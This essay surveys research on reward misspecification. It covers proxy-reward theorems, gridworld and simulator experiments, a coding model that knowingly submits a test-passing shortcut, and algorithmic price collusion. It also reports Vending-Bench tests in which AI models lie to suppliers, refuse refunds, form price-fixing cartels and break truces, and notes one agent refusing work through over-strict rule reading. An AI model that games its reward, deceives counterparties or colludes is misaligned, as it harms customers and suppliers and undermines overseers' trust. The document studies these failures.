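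This reply is doubtful because it confuses the number of outputs with the number of goals those outputs reflect. Suppose the shop's score is the quality of sales plus the quality of honesty. The score is a single number, but the system's weight is now 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 on both dimensions, so it spends 50 units on each and nothing is lost. Wang and Huang themselves express the designers' true objective as one number, a weighted sum of all the dimensions. A system trained on that number would have no incentive to depart from it, and Bowling and colleagues had already worked out when people's preferences allow such a number to exist.

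A single score would therefore cause no distortion if it ranked every result correctly, but it would cause as much as before if it left out honesty. The hard part is building an evaluator that accounts for everything important and weighs it properly, even for results unlike any it has evaluated before. Separate scores may still help people find out what went wrong, as Vamplew and colleagues argued, but that is a different advantage from preventing distortion.

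A system scored by an overall judge may also try to influence the judge. Wang and Huang conjecture that a system above some level of capability will start working to make its output harder to evaluate. Their argument, which they present as partial, is that ordinary work has diminishing returns. A weak system gains most from doing the job better, while a very capable one has already made the easy improvements and may gain more by weakening the evaluation. If so, a more capable system could serve its designers worse.

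### When the harm has no floor

In Wang and Huang's shop, honesty can fall to zero but no further. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when an incomplete reward leads to unlimited losses.

One example is a system that chooses what people see online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

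Suppose the system begins with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. It raises revenue and engagement together by taking as much as necessary from diversity and well-being, neither of which can go below zero.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
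| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the proxy also improves the overall result, because the site had been neglecting revenue and engagement. After the midpoint, each further gain in the proxy does more harm than good. Someone who tested the system early would have seen both the proxy and the overall result improving.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a better score. The proof requires the attributes to compete for the same limited resources and the system to keep going until it can't improve its score any further.

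The second theorem concerns unlimited harm. It assumes that an omitted attribute can fall far enough, and that pushing too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. One sufficient condition is that, as an attribute increases, the value of a further unit relative to the resources it uses falls almost to zero.

For example, suppose a shop divides 10 units between cash and goodwill, where negative goodwill means that customers campaign against the shop. An attribute with s units contributes 1 − 2⁻ˢ to the true objective.

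| Cash | Goodwill | True objective |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −30 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

A system rewarded for cash moves down the table for as long as it can. More cash soon adds almost nothing to the true objective, while each further loss of goodwill does more damage than the last. If goodwill can't go below −5, the harm stops at −30. If the true objective were cash plus goodwill, their sum would be 10 in every row and the incomplete reward would do no harm.

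Whether the theorem applies to a real job therefore depends on facts about that job, such as whether there is a limit to how bad things can get. A manager can't cut cleaning below zero but may be able to keep adding debt. Real managers also find ways to improve results without sacrificing another goal, such as a better delivery route, and a badly run business may have many of these. In the model, such improvements would only postpone when the system has to start taking from the goals outside its reward.

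Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the system to hold every omitted attribute exactly constant. Any rise in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but the system has to protect things that nobody has listed. The second is for people to keep changing the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most. On the website, they would reward revenue and engagement at the start and stop the system at the midpoint, where all four attributes matter equally. The second remedy works if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and doesn't interfere with their ability to change the reward. If a system might destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

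### How often is it safe to leave something out?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results depend on an assumption about how the goals compete. Skalse, Howe and colleagues drop that assumption in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* and ask whether a proxy could ever mislead. They call a proxy and a true reward unhackable if no policy scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Raising an unhackable proxy can therefore never lower the true reward, whatever path the training takes.

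In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic earns more than cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner prefers the reverse. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, the robot may ignore the kitchen, but a plan the owner likes less never earns a higher reward.

Rounding the values can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a reward of 1 for each never ranks a worse outcome above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together, but the simplified reward ranks it below them.

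The safe cases disappear once the robot may act at random. Take the reward that counts the attic and the bedroom, and compare two policies:

- Always clean the attic and nothing else. The proxy is 1 and the true reward is 1.
- Always clean the kitchen, and clean the attic nine times in ten. The proxy is 0.9 on average and the true reward is 1.9.

The first policy scores higher on the proxy, but the owner would much rather have the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that similar conflicts occur in every environment with finitely many states and actions, provided that the reward depends only on the current step. If all randomised policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, and neither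 does allowing only a little randomness.

Skalse and colleagues show that almost any finite set of policies has a useful unhackable proxy. This proxy ranks the policies differently from the true reward, but it doesn't score them all the same and never reverses the true order of any two. A designer could in principle use this result by letting a system choose only among a few approved plans. But the proof starts from the true reward, which the designer of an automated manager doesn't have.

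Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever reach those policies. For example, a reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the plates dirty, though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to discover that policy. The dangerous policies are those that score well on the proxy but do harm. In simulations, training has sometimes reached such policies suddenly, after the proxy and the true reward had risen together for a while.

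## How do strategies that nobody foresaw come about?

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximize the game's score. The researchers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

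Training favors whatever raises the boat's score, whether or not it looks like racing. Some of the agent's early, nearly random attempts will drift into the lagoon and hit a target or two. If they score well, later attempts stay there longer, and those that happen to arrive just as a target reappears score higher still. Each change only has to raise the score a little. A designer trying to predict the agent's behavior will mostly think of ways to go around the course, but the agent can try anything the controls allow.

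The same process also produces strategies that people welcome. AlphaZero became stronger at Go than its predecessors without seeing any human games. The algorithm cannot distinguish a brilliant move from a loophole, because it receives only a high score in both cases.

### Traffic, lockdowns and insulin

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied this process in simulated management problems. They trained systems on plausible proxies and separately measured the true objective, which the simulators could calculate.

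| Task | True objective | Proxy | Strategy found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control a few cars in highway traffic | Short journeys for everyone | Average speed | Stop on the ramp instead of joining the highway |
| Set pandemic restrictions | Health, the economy and low political cost | Health and the economy | Keep strict restrictions even when infections are low |
| Give insulin to a diabetic patient | Low health risk at a reasonable cost | Low health risk | Give more insulin, at greater expense |

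The traffic strategy works because a car that joins the highway slows down the cars already on it. Suppose 20 cars are on a 3-kilometre stretch and one is waiting on the ramp. If it joins, all 21 drive at 90 km/h and take two minutes. If it stays on the ramp, the other 20 drive at 108 km/h, and the proxy, average speed including the stationary car, rises by 14% to 103 km/h. But after the car has waited for an hour, the average journey time, which is the true objective to minimize, has more than doubled to almost four and a half minutes.

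Pan and colleagues also made the systems more capable by giving them larger networks, finer control over their actions, less noisy observations or more training. More capable systems often got a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies in the study, and for four of these it fell suddenly. In the traffic task, small networks let the car on the ramp join the highway, but networks above a certain size stopped it.

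Such a fall can happen even when the system's abilities improve gradually. In the invented figures below, a more capable system is better at both joining the highway and blocking the ramp, and training settles on whichever strategy gets more reward.

| Capability | Proxy reward for joining | Proxy reward for blocking | Strategy learned | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 50 | Joining | 80 |
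| 2 | 85 | 65 | Joining | 85 |
| 3 | 88 | 80 | Joining | 88 |
| 4 | 90 | 95 | Blocking | 10 |
| 5 | 91 | 105 | Blocking | 5 |

Someone tracking only the proxy reward would see it rise from 80 to 85, 88, 95 and 105, and would miss the true reward's fall from 88 to 10 between the third system and the fourth. Tests on the first three systems would show no sign of this fall unless somebody thought to measure how well those systems could block the ramp.

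The team therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored several detectors on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect detection gets 100%. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task. An unusual action can be a sign of an exploit or of a better way to do the job.

### Why a sensible proxy stops working

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused these simulators to find out why reasonable proxies fail. For each task they took an ordinary policy, such as a standard model of human driving, and confirmed that the proxy and the true reward were correlated under it. They then trained new policies on the proxy. Their version of the insulin task reverses the goals, so the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money.

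The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so −1 beats −2, and each row has its own scale.

| Task | Ordinary policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy, but kept close to the ordinary policy | Trained on the true objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

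Training only on the proxy, average speed, made the traffic result about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving. High average speed goes with short journeys when people drive normally, but human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely. The correlation came from ordinary driving, and it no longer held in situations that the new policy created.

For the fourth column, Laidlaw and colleagues subtracted a penalty that grew with how often the system was in situations, or took actions, that were rare under the ordinary policy. This worked better than comparing the policies one action at a time. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the ordinary one, but the small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A manager's exploit could develop in the same way, through many decisions that each look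 unremarkable.

Staying close to familiar behaviour also limits improvement. In the pandemic task, it raised the result only from −12.26 to −11.17, although much better policies existed. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead trained systems to do well under the worst true reward consistent with the observed correlation, and got better worst-case results than the earlier method. But if the ordinary policy never takes some action, the correlation puts no limit on how bad that action could be, and many unforeseen strategies consist of such actions.

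A corrected proxy can still have flaws that a longer search finds. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used simulated human preferences to repair the proxies for all three tasks, and the new policies did better than the ordinary ones. With longer training on the repaired rewards, the traffic and pandemic policies held up, but the insulin policy eventually got worse.

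### Are larger models worse, and do they change without warning?

Pan and colleagues used small networks built for single tasks. Later experiments with language models don't show that larger models generally exploit a reward more. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak AI judge checked each answer against a list of requirements. At the first checkpoint, the answers didn't meet about 39% of the requirements for which the judge gave new credit. This share rose by about 25 percentage points in all three models, and a stronger panel of judges still rated the larger models' answers as better. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, draws no general conclusion about the effect of size from comparisons between models, because their training and tasks differ too.

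The change can also be gradual. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduced six kinds of exploit, which emerged at very different times. Each emerged so gradually that the researchers had to report its start as a range of steps.

There can also be earlier signs. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a coding model on a set of tests with deliberate gaps. Its pass rate on those tests rose to 86%, but on a complete set of tests not used in training, it peaked at 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%.

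During the run, the team asked saved copies of the model to assess finished programs. Before cheating became common, the copies got better at judging whether a program was correct, then at predicting whether it would pass the tests, and then at explaining how a wrong program could pass. Copies that did well on these questions but rarely cheated at first cheated a lot after further training. In one example, the model at step 40 was already using a shortcut, which it mistook for a correct solution. At step 140, it wrote that the same shortcut did not solve the problem, but submitted it because it would pass the tests.

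Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tried to forecast the change before training. They recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with two known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts cheated. A model that cheated more at the start didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. The learning rate affected the onset, which came earlier when models made more attempts per problem or went from easy problems to hard ones.

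Their simulator tracks how likely the model is to solve each problem, cheat on it or do something else, and learns from a few small runs how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities. For eight new training plans with a larger model, its forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3%. Taking the median of five runs of each plan gave an error of 23.5%. The team also used the simulator to reorder the same problems, which nearly doubled the length of training before the onset.

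These forecasts partly address the worry about sudden changes, but they require earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the cheating. They can therefore predict when a known exploit will take over, but not which new exploit a system will discover.

### A firm that never spends its savings

The targets in the boat race marked out a route to the finish, but the agent treated hitting them as the whole task. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how little reward for a useful step it takes to cause this. Their example has three states, and in two of them the system can choose to stay or move on. As a firm with invented numbers, it looks like this:

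- In a month of ordinary trading, the firm earns 0. If it tries to build up a cash reserve, it has a 2% chance each month of completing one.
- In a month with a full reserve, it earns −1, because the money sits idle. It can keep the reserve or invest it.
- In a month when it invests, it earns 100, and then returns to ordinary trading.

The firm should build up a reserve and invest it as soon as possible. Let ε be the 2% chance and M the 100 from investing. For every month with a full reserve, the firm then has one month of investing and on average 1/ε = 50 months of trading. Its average reward per month is

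ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε) = 0.02 × 99 / 1.04 = 1.90

Suppose the designers want to encourage saving, so they give the system a reward of 5, one twentieth of what investing earns, for each month with a full reserve.

| Policy | Proxy reward per month | True reward per month |
|---|---|---|
| Never save | 0 | 0 |
| Save, then invest | 2.02 | 1.90 |
| Save, then keep the cash forever | 5 | −1 |

The system will hoard the cash, which is the worst policy under the true reward. Investing earns a reward of 100, but the firm then gets none for about 50 months. Keeping the reserve earns 5 every month.

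The break-even reward for a month of holding cash is εM/(1 + ε), or 1.96. Any higher reward makes hoarding the best policy, so a bonus worth 2% of the investment is enough to cause it. If the firm had a 50% chance of completing a reserve each month, the break-even reward would be 33. The risk of hoarding therefore depends on both the size of the bonus and how often the system can reach the real goal.

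Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment sensitive to this mistake. The system can reach its most rewarding states only rarely, and it can occupy a promising but unrewarding state much more often. They prove the result only for the three-state example and leave a general theorem to future work. The example also treats cash purely as a means to investment, whereas a real firm's cash reserve also protects it in a bad year. A designer who wanted that protection would need to decide how much cash was enough.

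A reward function can give credit for means as if they were ends, even if nobody adds a bonus on purpose. People judge a step partly by where it leads. In the firm's case, reaching a full reserve is worth about 95 more than being in ordinary trading, once we count everything likely to follow. If a reward learned from people's choices consisted of 96% true reward and 4% this long-run value, hoarding would again be the best policy. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which an agent with a learned reward had to cross a ladder to get a key but climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

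They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer and longer periods. If the reward favours these short exercises, and cured patients leave, the system may earn the most reward by repeating the first exercise forever. The provider could fix that, but the system might then get stuck at another stage of treatment.

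Designers can reward a useful step without letting the system gain by repeating it. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues showed that a certain kind of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, this bonus adds reward when the system reaches a useful state and subtracts the same amount when it leaves. The firm would get 5 when it completed its reserve, nothing for keeping it, and −5 when it spent it. Hoarding would then earn −1 a month, as it does under the true reward. Because the best policy stays the same, the bonus can't correct a bad reward, though it makes a good one easier to learn from.

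### What can a toy world show?

Researchers use small artificial worlds because they can see the true reward, change one thing at a time and train again. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, note that most recent cases of reward hacking were discovered after the fact in large commercial models, which outsiders can't retrain. They tested language models on text versions of 2017 gridworlds (small worlds made of square cells). The prompts listed the available actions but not the goal.

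One of these worlds is a miniature boat race. GPT-5-mini kept stepping on and off a single arrow tile, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps. GPT-5-mini averaged 9 points of visible reward and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 24. Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour reward hacking, but that description doesn't fit well because the loop earned less of the visible reward than completing laps did. In another world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high safety score for not avoiding a shutdown tile, because it had mistaken the tile for something to collect. The researchers found this mistake only by reading the model's reasoning, since a score in a toy world can be misleading about why a system behaved well or badly.

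They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward, and the gap between visible and true reward grew. They attribute this to the models already being able to earn some reward at the start, so that they settled on a familiar strategy before trying the safer ones. Encouraging the models to explore more didn't solve the problem.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The robot can vacuum up one load of dirt at a time and empty it into the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that look clean. The true reward counts the loads that reach the bin.

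The robot can exploit the sensor by covering the dirt or by picking up a load and never delivering it. Each raises the sensor's count by one, just as proper cleaning does. Osei compared two hand-written policies and found that the one that cleaned properly averaged 23.9 on the sensor, against 24.0 for one that covered all the dirt. The scores were almost the same, but covering the dirt took fewer steps because it takes a single action and avoids the trip to the bin, which adds nothing to the count.

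After 500 practice episodes with the proxy, the trained robot finished with a count of 23 and a true reward of 0. It had used the rug twice. Since 20 cells looked clean at the start, the robot must also have picked up a third patch of dirt and kept it. However, Osei's separate tally for the same run records a rise of only two in the sensor's count, which would make the final count 22. The evidence that the robot used the rug is therefore stronger than the evidence that it kept a load of dirt without delivering it.

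Nobody told the robot to use the rug, and the comparison with the hand-written policies shows that the sensor did not reward honest cleaning more than cheating. But Osei had built the gap on purpose, included an action for covering dirt, and trained and tested the robot on the same layout. The experiment shows how an agent can find an available exploit, but not how often designers leave one by accident or how many a more capable system would find in a real business. Osei could penalise both exploits because they were the only two and already known. Osei could also see that the robot was cheating because the program counted the loads in the bin, whereas the owner of a real shop may have only the equivalent of the sensor.

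## What happens when an AI is told to run a business for profit?

Economists have trained programs to set prices, one small part of running a business, with profit as the only reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing firms, each with its own pricing program. The programs couldn't communicate and started with no knowledge of markets, but they learned to keep prices well above the competitive level.

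### Pricing programs that stop competing

In each round, both programs choose one of 15 prices. A unit costs a firm 1 to make, and customers usually buy the cheaper product. If each firm does the best it can against the other's current price, both end up charging about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92.

Each program keeps a table of estimates. The table has a row for every pair of prices the firms might have charged in the last round, and a column for every price the program could charge next, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit to come, with later profit counting slightly less. After each round, the program updates the entry for the price it has just charged. In the main experiment, the rule was

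new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the next row)

The programs chose mostly random prices at first and experimented less over time. The team measured their final profits on a scale where 0% was the competitive profit and 100% was the profit a single owner would make. The programs averaged between 70% and 90% across a wide range of settings, and 85% in the main experiment. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

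High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. The team therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in the next round, and both prices went back up over the following rounds. The table uses the study's demand formula and two invented prices to show why this response keeps prices high.

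| Prices | Profit of the firm that cuts | Profit of its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.80 | 0.327 | 0.327 |
| One cuts to 1.60 | 0.363 | 0.218 |
| The rival matches the cut | 0.272 | 0.272 |

The price cut earns the first firm a little under 0.04 in one round and costs it more than 0.05 in the next. A program that considers only one round's profit would make the cut, but one that also counts later profit and has learned that its rival retaliates will not.

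The reward was correct from each firm's point of view, because the programs raised profit. The extra profit came from customers, whose interests the reward did not include. Price-fixing law is also awkward to apply here, because it mostly prohibits agreements and these programs never made one.

Other economists doubt that this would happen so easily in a real market. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. One difficulty is that the programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, which is more than a thousand years of daily price changes, so a firm would have to train its program in a simulation first. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022) that the result also depends on what the program learns from each round.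 When the program could calculate what other prices would have earned, and updated its entries for them too, prices ended up much closer to the competitive level.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't see what the software was rewarded for.

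Language models don't need the long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put them in a similar pricing game, and the models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of their instructions substantially changed how far above that level the prices were.

### $500 and one simulated year

Setting prices is only part of a manager's job. Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents behave over long periods, has them run a whole small business in *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and a simulated vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and deals with complaints. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row goes out of business. Running the business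 for a simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

In the simulation, suppliers may quote absurd prices or send something other than what they promised, reliable suppliers can close, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

Andon told the model that it would be judged "solely" on the bank balance at the end of the year and that unrealised profits wouldn't count. Andon also told it to do whatever it takes, according to *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), a news article about the test. A satisfied customer, an honest reputation and a full storeroom on the last day therefore add nothing to the score beyond any money they have already brought in.

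In a second version, called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can email, trade with and pay each other, but each has its own score.

### From February to July 2026

In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year of running a vending machine business with $8,017. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who had bought an expired Snickers bar. The model agreed to a refund but then decided not to pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters". When it reviewed the year, it listed avoiding refunds among its successful strategies.

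It also lied to suppliers. According to Claude World, a blog about the model, it got a 40% discount from one by claiming to be a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it had been buying from other suppliers. In the Arena it organised an agreement to fix the price of bottled water at $3, and when a rival ran out of Kit Kats it raised its price for them by 75%. Futurism adds that it sent rivals to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later.

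Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better than earlier Claude models. It still fixed prices, but did so less, and it showed none of the other misconduct that Andon had reported in those models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*. It also made less money. Its honesty may have reduced its earnings, but Andon found another possible cause. At its highest effort setting, the model used about five times as many words of reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. It also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, a separate Andon test that doesn't involve suppliers or refunds.

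The improvement didn't carry over to the next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5, tested in June, made up a competing offer to pressure a supplier. It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. In an Arena game against Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, it was the only model to initiate price collusion. In other business simulations Andon runs internally, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

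In July, Claude Opus 5 set a record of $11,182, averaged over five solo years. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models. In the Arena, it broke 11 truces with rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it recognised that price-fixing might violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

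The models could report each other to a management address, but every message got the same automatic reply and no action followed. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models were paying $1.50 per bottle of water when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14.

Sol's price cut gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 sent an angry email but declined to report Sol, calling its conduct competitive, not fraudulent. When Opus 5 then matched Sol's price of $2.14, Sol complained to management and demanded that Opus 5 be penalized. Calvano's programs learned over many rounds that a rival would respond to a price cut, whereas here a language model worked out the agreement, the betrayal and the complaint from its instructions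 and what it already knew.

### The September test

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that collusion had disappeared in September tests of three new models, each run for six solo years and four Arena games. Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time.

But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one email it listed what its previous distributor had supposedly charged for a range of drinks and snacks. Every figure was about 79% of the real price. It also claimed to have bought from that distributor for months, though the relationship had lasted about three weeks.

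In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price. The lie cut the cost of each soda by 26%, and the score included no penalty for it.

Models often get prices wrong by mistake, so Andon needed a rule for telling lies from mistakes. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This rule probably misses some lies, since a model can invent a number without its reasoning showing it.

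GPT-6 Sol was the first OpenAI model that Andon had seen lie to suppliers. It also kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers.

The change from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without becoming honest in general. Andon's tests don't show what in Anthropic's training caused the change. Price-fixing may have been easier to train away because it has a name, a law against it and many written examples, while a false quote in a negotiation can pass for ordinary haggling.

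### Did the misconduct pay?

GPT-6 Astra had the highest balance in September, $15,515, and Andon never saw it lie. The table compares it with other models that have both a solo balance published by Andon and reports of their conduct. Some of those reports come from Arena games.

| Model | Average balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No lies |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
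| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes, joined cartels, ignored refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Lied to suppliers, denied refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, proposed a price floor and undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, lied to suppliers, refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, fixed prices, avoided refunds |
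| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices |

The models with the cleanest records are at the top and bottom of the table, so profit did not require misconduct. GPT-5.5 also beat Opus 4.7 head to head in April, though it earned less when run alone. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) credits it with clean tactics, citing Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and so had an interest in the result. The order in the middle of the table is uncertain because a model's results vary a lot between runs. Andon gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5.

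Refusing refunds brought in very little. Over six Arena games, Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds and GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655, a difference of about $108 per game. Sol still won the July round with about $7,400, while Opus 5 made about $7,000. The models also had plenty of honest profit left to make. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that Andon estimates a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year. Astra made a quarter of that. Wang and Huang conjectured that systems would turn to manipulation after the easy improvements ran out, but these models lied to suppliers while most of the honest profit was still available.

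The comparison between models doesn't isolate the effect of dishonesty on profit, though. Astra may have earned more because it is a better manager, and it might have earned even more by lying. A proper test would have the same model run the same business with and without dishonesty. The fake soda quote suggests that a lie can increase profit when everything else stays the same. If developers trained a model for long enough on the final balance, training would reinforce such emails whenever they brought in money, just as it reinforced the detour into the lagoon in the boat race.

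### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs also has models run businesses with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench* (MMM-Bench), three models each launched five online businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 for each business. The models had bank accounts, debit cards, web hosting and the ability to take payments, and they had to come up with their own business ideas. One business sold funeral programmes printed the same day, and another sold energy-code reports to builders.

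*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes businesses that AI models ran under a few rules. The models were not allowed to contact strangers to sell to them. They had to make refunds easy, deliver within 24 hours and offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. All 15 businesses lost money. In the table, spending is each model's revenue plus its total loss.

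| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | −$256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least. Its advertising cost $65 for each business. It asked for human help 21 times and wouldn't agree to websites' terms of service for the businesses it ran. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned customers away. Every business in the test lost money, so a model that left all five bank accounts untouched would have broken even and done better than all of them.

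Andon says Astra had calculated that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, reports that Andon thinks this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data. The conclusion was nevertheless correct for the next 77 hours.

Profit over such a short period penalises most of what it takes to start a business. Suppose an owner spends $300 on advertising in the first three days and gains regular customers who bring in $10 a day from then on. On day 3 the owner is $300 behind an owner who did nothing. The two are level after 33 days, and by the end of the year the advertiser is $3,320 ahead. Profit is calculated the same way on day 3 and at the end of the year, but it ranks the two owners in opposite orders.

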